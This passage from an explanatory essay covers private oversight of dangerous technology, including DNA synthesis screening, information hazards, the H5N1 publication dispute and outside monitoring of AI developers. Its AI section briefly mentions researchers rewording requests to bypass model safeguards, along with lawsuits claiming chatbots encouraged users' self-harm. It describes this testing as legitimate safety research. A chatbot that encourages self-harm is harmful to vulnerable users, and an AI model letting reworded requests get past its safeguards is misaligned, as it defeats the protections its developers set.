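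The result depends heavily on *r*. If a supplier declines the order without reporting it, *r* may be close to zero, and a patient buyer will eventually succeed at any level of coverage below 100%. Reporting therefore matters about as much as refusing. A buyer who can easily tell which suppliers don't screen will also succeed every time, so Sentinel's staff oppose public lists of companies that do, though such a list would reward screening and let outsiders check it. Their model for deterrence is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped to cut car theft in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison seems generous, because the transmitter led police to the thief, while a refused order doesn't help them find the buyer unless someone reports it.

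Technical change may also weaken the system. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel's staff concede that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and that more capable AI may make many current checks inadequate unless developers improve them. They remain optimistic, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working. Alexanian had just left IBBIS to lead Sentinel's programme on DNA.

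### The rules in December 2026

The United States has the most developed rules, and they apply to buyers. Under a framework of April 2024, recipients of federal life-science grants had to buy only from suppliers that screened, but a supplier's own declaration that it did so was enough. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, as noted in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

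NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new terms. Grant recipients must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will approve the screening tools and test them and the suppliers with trial attacks. A benchtop machine must not run any job that an approved tool has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. A grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

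This policy is roughly the boycott that the Berkeley scientists never voted on, but organised by the government. Like the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976, it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories and companies, which can still buy from anyone. NIST's part depends on funding from Congress, and a later president could withdraw the policy.

Two bills would go further. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, which would have the Commerce Department require gene suppliers to screen all orders and customers. H.R. 10197 is a similar bill in the House. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

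Britain has only voluntary guidance on screening, though IFP notes that the government named compulsory screening a priority in 2025. One estimate puts the benefit to British society at £3.50 for every £1 spent. Most of that benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate is only as reliable as its assumption about how likely they are. In the European Union, the Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening a legal duty, but the European Parliament and the member states must first approve it. When IFP published its report in June 2026, no government had put a general screening mandate into effect.

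The American policy will reach some suppliers abroad. Sentinel's staff spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Nobody has published a count of the suppliers that will seek certification, so the policy's coverage is unknown. The coverage of laws that bound every domestic supplier would be easier to measure. About 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States and 11% are in the EU, so such laws would cover 36% if Congress and the EU both passed them. Adding China, which has another 33%, would bring the total to about 70%, and reaching Sentinel's target of 80% would still depend on suppliers in smaller markets.

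## 2005–2026: who authorises a private monitor, and what it may publish

Sentinel Bio's staff set their own target of having more than 80% of DNA suppliers screen orders. Their donors could make them drop it, but the suppliers, the biologists who buy DNA and the people a synthetic virus might kill have no say. Most private monitors are in a similar position. Political theorists were already working on this general problem in the early 2000s, when protesters accused the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) of answering to nobody.

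### Accountability without elections

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call a body accountable if someone has the right to hold it to standards, judge whether it has met them and punish it if it has not. In their delegation model, that right belongs to whoever gave the body its power, while in their participation model it belongs to the people its decisions affect.

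A national election satisfies both models, because voters choose a government and then live under it. Nobody can hold such a vote for a global body, and it is hard to say who would vote in one. If being affected by a body's decisions were enough to qualify, anyone who buys petrol could demand a say in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

The IAEA does well under the delegation model because governments created it, pay for it and choose its director general. Private monitors do badly because activists or scientists usually start them without asking anyone's permission. Grant and Keohane note that few non-governmental organisations have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their members and donors.

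Such groups still have reputations to lose. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, an oil installation that Shell planned to sink at sea, held 5,000 tons of oil. After a campaign that badly damaged Shell, Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. Grant and Keohane treat this reputational risk as a form of accountability, since donors, journalists and other campaigners stop listening to a group that raises too many false alarms. But Greenpeace's admission came after Shell had already abandoned its plan.

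These pressures work best on weak organisations. A group with a loyal public and a secure income can survive a bad mistake, so as a group grows, its lack of formal accountability matters more. In 2003 the One World Trust scored seven non-governmental organisations, six companies and five intergovernmental bodies on accountability, and found no significant difference between the three types. The sample was too small to prove much, but it doesn't support the idea that private groups are unusually unaccountable.

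### Consent, removal, openness and alternatives

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, which an institution may lack even if people believe it is legitimate. They argue that an institution can have this right without being perfectly just or democratic. It should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, do roughly what it claims to do, and provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed. It should also give outsiders enough information to check its performance and argue for different standards.

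Buchanan and Keohane developed their criteria with rule-making bodies such as the WTO in mind, and private monitors enter their theory mainly as outsiders who gather and interpret information about those bodies. The criteria are still useful for judging a private monitor, although a group that only publishes reports governs nobody and so needs less justification than one that decides which scientists may see a dangerous file. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, adds that legitimacy depends partly on the communities that must accept an institution's authority.

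The consent of those being monitored matters less than it may seem. Members of the gene-synthesis consortium agreed to their code, but most governments covered by the BioWeapons Monitor never agreed to be covered. A right to refuse would protect the governments most worth monitoring. Buchanan and Keohane similarly reject requiring every state to consent to a global institution, because that would give tyrannies a veto. The people a monitor claims to protect have a stronger case for a say, but hardly any private monitor has asked them.

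The means of removing a monitor are a greater weakness, because donors can close one for reasons that may have little to do with its work. The Sunshine Project ran out of money in the same month that its investigation ended in a record fine. A careless group with a patient donor might last for decades. Even IBBIS answers to its Swiss supervisor only for its spending, not for its judgements about danger.

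A monitor has more control over its own openness. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic examine it, which leads a sensible buyer to assume the worst. Because monitors demand openness from laboratories and companies, they would find it hard to justify refusing it themselves. They can easily name their funders and publish their methods and corrections.

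In 2018, Revill and colleagues listed 32 international bodies that could help govern dual-use biology, from Interpol to the International Union of Microbiological Societies. But most of them hold meetings, write guidance or train people, and none routinely inspects the world's biological laboratories. A private monitor of biology therefore has a stronger claim to be useful than one that repeated the IAEA's work on declared uranium.

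### Experts and the people at risk

Private experts have sometimes done better than government ones. University seismologists were right about the Kara Sea shock when American officials were wrong, and the Sunshine Project exposed infections that federal inspectors had missed. A public vote is very unlikely to have produced better answers.

Critics object that a few unelected experts, mostly from rich countries and often with the same donors, decide which dangers deserve attention. The civil-society groups that opposed the 2006 vote on DNA screening made a similar complaint. This objection has little force on questions of fact, such as how easily a virus spreads, but virologists have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking for a better vaccine or who should bear it.

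Most people infected with H5N1 bird flu in the 2000s lived in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. A panel of American security experts could easily overlook that grievance.

Grant and Keohane concede that poor countries, and even more so their citizens, often lack the means to hold powerful bodies to account. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing a procedure from administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it. A private monitor could do this with its list of dangerous research. The people who comment would not represent humanity as a whole, but the experts who compile the list would have to defend their choices to outsiders.

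### True information that causes harm

Experts cannot always publish their reasons safely, because the reasons may themselves be information hazards. Unlike a false rumour, a true fact cannot be corrected, and it stays useful to anyone who has learned it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these hazards into types.

Bostrom's categories in *types of information hazards* help to show which hazards a monitor can edit out of a report. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a "data hazard", and an editor can cut it. An "idea hazard" is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An "attention hazard" arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact that people could already have known. Editing does little to reduce the last two, because a monitor can hardly warn people about a danger without mentioning it.

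Nielsen (2023) recounts in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee he knew a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Anyone who wanted to build it would still have needed plutonium, which is hard to make and tightly controlled. Nielsen also thinks early warnings about AI inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies.

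### Ten people with the same secret

The decision to publish rarely belongs to one person. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the best for everyone and can each act alone. If they all follow their own judgement, someone will act more often than is good for the group, because one person who underestimates the harm is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

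Suppose that ten people hold a file that is too dangerous to release, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

More holders mean more risk, even if each is more careful. With 100 holders and an error rate of 0.5% each, the chance that at least one errs is still 39%.

A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, lists three remedies. Members of the group can decide together, talk to one another before acting, or defer to what the others believe or do. Suppose the ten agree to release a file only if a minimum number of them think it is safe. The table gives the chance of a mistake for several minimums. Its last column covers a harmless, useful file and assumes each person has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous.

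| Number who must agree to release | Chance of releasing a dangerous file | Chance of suppressing a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Almost zero |
| 2 of 10 | 9% | Almost zero |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
| 6 of 10 | Almost zero | 3% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost zero | 89% |

Requiring a second or third opinion removes most of the danger and blocks almost no useful work. Requiring unanimity blocks far more, because a group of ten will usually include one member nervous enough to object.

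Real groups do worse than this because their members' mistakes are not independent. If all ten had the same training and always made the same mistake, a dangerous file would get out 5% of the time under any of these rules. Members may also share an interest in withholding information. A committee of Texas A&M administrators would probably have voted to keep the university's infection records private, so it was good that Edward Hammond did not need their agreement.

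*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends people who act alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a fair defence of whistle-blowers, but it is less convincing for dangerous pathogens, because publishing a method, unlike a group's mistaken decision to delay publication, cannot be undone.

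### The influenza papers of 2011–2013

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. Both projects had received American public money. Officials began to look closely at the risk of misuse only when the teams had results to publish.

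The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals. It also wanted the government to find a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

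In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. It resembled the biologists' pause of 1974, except that the most disputed work was already finished. Participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva that February, including people from countries that had supplied the original viruses, preferred full publication after a delay.

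At the end of March the board reversed itself. It supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers were clearer about the limits of the danger, including that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, and several members now gave more weight to the benefits for disease surveillance. Officials had also found no workable way to share the details with selected scientists, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing very little. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the decision, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

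Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June, Fouchier's after the Dutch government granted him an export licence. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, about ten months later than planned, but those with American funding had to wait for new US rules before resuming work.

The board had good reasons to change its mind, but it had entered the dispute too late. By then Fouchier had described his findings at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts, which left many people able to leak the details. A custodian like IBBIS, which now releases Microsoft's protein data in tiers, might have given the board the middle option it wanted. No one is known to have misused the papers. That is reassuring, but misuse would probably be rare even if publication had been a mistake.

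### Review before the experiment

John Steinbruner and three colleagues at the University of Maryland had already suggested a way to catch such work earlier. Their 2007 report, *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, proposed compulsory review in three tiers. A committee at the researcher's institution would review work of potential concern, and a national authority would review work of moderate concern. An international body would approve and oversee the small number of projects of extreme concern, such as those involving smallpox.

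Scientists and laboratories would need licences, and the rules would apply to universities, companies and government biodefence programmes. Independent reviewers would weigh the expected benefits against the risks and ask whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Under this system, the influenza teams would have needed outside approval before they started.

Early review also reduces the unilateralist's curse, since nobody can leak a result that does not exist yet. The law would apply to everyone, including the private companies that NIH's rules did not bind in the 1970s.

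The plan had serious difficulties. Reviewers would know only about projects that scientists declared, and a researcher may not foresee that an ordinary experiment will produce something dangerous. An international office that held all the most worrying proposals would be a target for thieves. The greatest obstacle was political, because governments would have had to let foreigners review their biodefence work only six years after the United States had rejected inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. No international system of this kind exists. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for reviewing certain dangerous experiments, but it covered only those with federal funding.

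### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but cells build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the natural enemies of bacteria could not attack it, so it might spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

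They thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. They wanted scientists not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to work on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

Nobody had appointed these 38 people, but they had a good claim to attention because some of them had hoped to make mirror cells and were now arguing against their own research. They also released a technical report of about 300 pages so that other scientists could check their reasoning.

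Publishing the warning seems to have been the right choice, though it carried some risk of attracting people who might misuse the idea. Scientists had already discussed mirror organisms in print for years, and there was no working method for the warning to reveal. Researchers and funders could also hardly agree to avoid something they had not heard of. The authors made the decision together after long private discussion.

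Participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting discussed mirror life in February 2025, and specialists met again in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. There was broad support for not making mirror bacteria, but less agreement on which earlier steps to avoid. For example, a mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) could help chemists make new medicines, but it would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Restricting it would hinder that research now to protect against a danger that may be decades away.

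No treaty yet bans making mirror bacteria for peaceful research, though the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making them as weapons. Nobody is known to have made any. For now, restraint depends mainly on funders and a few capable laboratories, much as it did in 1974.

### A vulnerable world and the case for surveillance

Voluntary restraint does not stop someone who wants to cause a disaster. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

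As Nielsen explains, that condition has three parts: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, the world cannot reliably solve its common problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom concludes that a vulnerable world would need much stronger global governance, and policing that could stop almost anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" watch for danger.

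Bostrom presents this as an extreme measure and does not claim to have proved the hypothesis. Nielsen considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an American military chief who knew a good deal about explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake is a good reason to take unlikely-sounding dangers seriously, but it is a weak justification for watching everyone on Earth.

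False alarms would also be a severe problem. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and the system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. Officials would have to investigate more than 8,000 innocent people for every plotter they found, or punish people on very weak evidence.

People who ran such a system could also use it against their critics, as the Soviet and East German secret police did with much cruder tools. Nielsen asks whether designers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong enough guarantees to protect people's liberties while suppressing catastrophic risks. He sees much room for improvement because most existing systems have had little outside oversight, but he leaves the design to later work. In the preface to the book by Beard and colleagues,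 the astronomer Martin Rees asks how to balance privacy, security and freedom when a small group could cause global devastation, but he doesn't offer an answer.

Bostrom also favours the milder approach of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better detection of disease outbreaks. He doubts that this would be enough in a vulnerable world. If the vulnerable world hypothesis were false, this approach would still do some good, whereas universal surveillance would have taken away people's privacy for very little benefit.

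Policing citizens does not protect anyone from their government either. The Soviet Union watched its people closely while itself running a huge illegal germ-weapons programme. Bostrom proposes global governance to address this, but governments that could not agree on visits to vaccine plants seem unlikely to accept it.

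## 2016–2026: watching AI developers from outside

Watching AI developers is a much smaller job than the surveillance of everyone on Earth that Bostrom imagined, because only a few dozen companies train highly capable models. Outsiders can do much of this work without the companies' permission.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, tested COMPAS, a program that courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Its developer kept the formula secret. The reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, then looked up who had faced new charges within two years. Among those who had not, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both sets of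 figures were right. Outside access to the scores made possible a debate, which continues, about which kind of fairness matters more.

### What scorecards count

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled mainly by American academics, scores developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and oversight.

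The team contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team gathered public evidence on six more companies that it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. An AI agent also searched for this evidence. On average, it found evidence the team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed evidence the team had found on eight. The agent used a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under review, but people checked everything it retrieved.

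The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same and the team made others stricter, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

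A high score is evidence that a company is candid, not that its models are safe. A company earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, and in principle it could earn that point even if the thresholds were recklessly high. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI, tries to grade safety itself. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to give each company an overall score out of 4.3.

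| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
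| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety. The institute's text gives the best existential-safety grade as C-, but its table shows none above D+. The letter grades also exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.30 would have kept it at C+.

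The index is most reliable on what companies promise, because anyone can compare published documents. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The index is much less reliable on what companies do, since the institute concedes that it cannot check their claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For instance, it could not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this information.

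The Future of Life Institute also has its own views, and its AI Safety Index partly grades companies on them. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, and another rewards them for answering the institute's survey. A careful company might reasonably do neither. Still, the grades seem to put some pressure on companies. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had answered the survey by July 2025, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). A year later Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered too, though xAI had stopped.

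### Incident records and what they miss

Incident databases record failures rather than the precautions that scorecards mostly measure. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many technology companies, launched the best known, the AI Incident Database, in 2020. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, of harm or near-harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. Editors group reports of the same event into one incident, and by 2025 they had recorded more than 1,000 incidents. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

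The number of recorded incidents depends on both how many occur and what share of them people report, so a 56% rise doesn't mean that AI became 56% more harmful. If actual incidents had stayed level and the share reported had risen from 10% to 15.6%, the count would have grown by the same 56%. Some of the increase is surely real, since far more people were using AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judges that work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. But the database alone can't separate growth in incidents from growth in reporting.

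The database also draws heavily on English-language news, which biases it toward what reporters cover, such as famous companies, strange chatbot conversations and faked videos of celebrities. Someone refused a loan by a faulty program may never learn that software made the decision. The database also doesn't record how often people use each product, so a popular chatbot will collect more incidents than an obscure one even if the popular one is safer. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because airlines must report accidents and the number of flights is roughly known. The AI database is more useful for learning how systems fail than for ranking developers by safety.

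Lawsuits can sometimes uncover internal records that reporters could not get, because a court can order a company to hand them over. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed the self-harm of users who then killed themselves. Official reporting may help less than hoped. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the reports are confidential. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

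### Counting chillers in Texas

AI companies can hide their models more easily than their data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds large data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the cooling equipment for billions of dollars' worth of chips is hard to hide. Analysts look for cooling units covered in fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Local permits add details. For example, American operators usually have to tell a public agency how many diesel generators they will install, because the generators pollute the air.

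Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the analysts turn cooling equipment into an estimate of "IT power", the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

They estimate the capacity of a unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. If they don't already know how many chips the building holds, they can work that out from the power:

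number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

One of the sites Epoch describes in detail is in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each of the eight buildings 103 MW of IT power. An Nvidia B200 chip can draw about 1.2 kW, and the rest of the equipment adds roughly 74%. One building could therefore run

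103,000 kW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

Each B200 does about 2.5 times as much work per second as the older H100, which Epoch uses as its unit of computing capacity, so the building has the capacity of about 125,000 H100s. Epoch puts the building at 127,000 and the whole site at 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch had six sources for Abilene's total power, which includes cooling and other losses. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, or about 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts across eight buildings, and the analysts settled on 147 MW per building. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Abilene, that would mean IT power of about 590 to 1,150 MW, or 0.7 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, even if the analysts have identified the chips correctly.

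In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six of the buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is exactly 103 MW per building, the figure Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported. The match adds little independent confirmation, because both companies work on the same project. The chillers and permits are better evidence, though less precise, because the companies have less control over what outsiders can learn from them.

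Estimates can be wrong when analysts misidentify equipment or buildings. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook one kind of cooler for another and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 they cut their estimate for Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert told them some buildings were not for AI.

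Even a correct estimate of cooling capacity can be a poor guide to IT power. For a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and a permit implied almost exactly the same. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts IT power at only 79 MW per building, presumably because Google installed much more cooling than its chips normally need.

### Checking announcements and permits

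Outsiders can also use aerial and satellite photographs to check what companies tell the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the announcement was at best optimistic.

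In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI had permission for 15. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone could count the turbines and compare the total with a specific limit, and a local authority had power over the permit, but there is no equivalent limit on what xAI trains inside the building.

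### What a building cannot reveal

In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that outsiders can learn little from satellite images about the number and type of chips in a data centre or how much power it uses. Epoch has since shown that outsiders can estimate power fairly well. The larger limitation is that power sets only an upper limit on what the owner can do. The private seismologists of the 1990s could tell an earthquake from an explosion, but a working chiller looks the same whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering everyday questions.

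SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Abilene's chips can in theory perform about 2 × 10^21 operations a second. If they managed 40% of that, the site would pass California's threshold in

10^26 / (0.4 × 2 × 10^21) ≈ 125,000 seconds

which is about 35 hours. An analyst who buys a new image every month could miss the whole training run, and would be unlikely to recognise it in any case. A company can also divide a run between several sites, or rent space in somebody else's. Epoch often doesn't know who is using a building, and marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative.

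Outsiders have to examine a model to learn what data went into it, what it can do and how well its safeguards work, because images don't show these things.

### Testing a model without its maker's blessing

Anyone with an account can test a public model. Researchers measure how often it gives dangerous instructions, whether rewording a request bypasses its safeguards, and whether it treats people differently by race or language. They can repeat the tests after an update to see what has changed.

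Rare failures are the main difficulty. If 1,000 independent tests produce no harmful answers, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a chatbot that receives 100 million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 300,000 harmful answers daily. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a researcher would need about three million tests with no harmful answers, which is expensive and may get the account closed for suspicious behaviour.

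Outsiders also can't tell whether a model did well on a safety test because it is safe or because its training data included the test. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The public version of a model also usually has filters, so its answers show little about what the model could do for an employee or thief with access to an unfiltered version.

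Companies' terms of service also deter researchers. They commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, extract data automatically or study how the system works, and good research may require all three. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would produce near-copies of film frames. Criminal law is now less of a worry. A group of academics and journalists sued the US government in 2016 because the main federal anti-hacking law seemed to make it a crime to break a website's terms, and in 2020 a judge ruled that doing so was not by itself a crime under that law. But companies can still close an account or sue for breach of contract.

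In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI safety research. Companies would promise not to sue people who did this research in good faith and followed the rules for disclosing flaws. They would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

Companies object, with some reason, that a criminal asking for a nerve-agent recipe can claim to be a researcher too. To address this, the proposal would let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers in advance or review suspensions afterwards. This would work well for established academics but less well for someone like Southen, who had no institution to vouch for him. A promise also binds only the company that makes it. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a related request to exempt AI research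 from the law on digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms, which it had no power to change. The transparency index now puts mild pressure on developers by giving a point to those that disclose their policy on suing good-faith researchers.

### What employees may disclose

Employees are the only people who can tell outsiders about a model that no customer has used. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the publicity. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns in public if there was no adequate confidential channel. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws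 mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

SB 53 partly fixes this in California. It bars frontier model developers from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk roughly as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not qualify. It also covers only reports to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, not to journalists or private monitors.

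The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and, in limited cases, people who go public because the authorities failed to act. In the United States, a Senate bill from May 2025 would create federal protection for whistleblowers, but it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Some limits on what employees disclose are justified, because an employee may know only part of the story and a leaked document could contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse. But a monitor that has no inside sources must rely on what the company chooses to publish. The Future of Life Institute devoted 16 of its 35 survey questions to whistleblowing. It found Meta's written policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so even a reasonable written policy may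 not persuade employees to speak.

### Who escapes notice

Most of these methods work best on large American companies that sell to the public. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and neither answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Chinese developers' low scores may partly reflect a system in which they report to the government instead of publishing policies voluntarily. The institute now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this. It still found no published safety framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and Chinese regulators publish little that would let outsiders judge what they require in practice.

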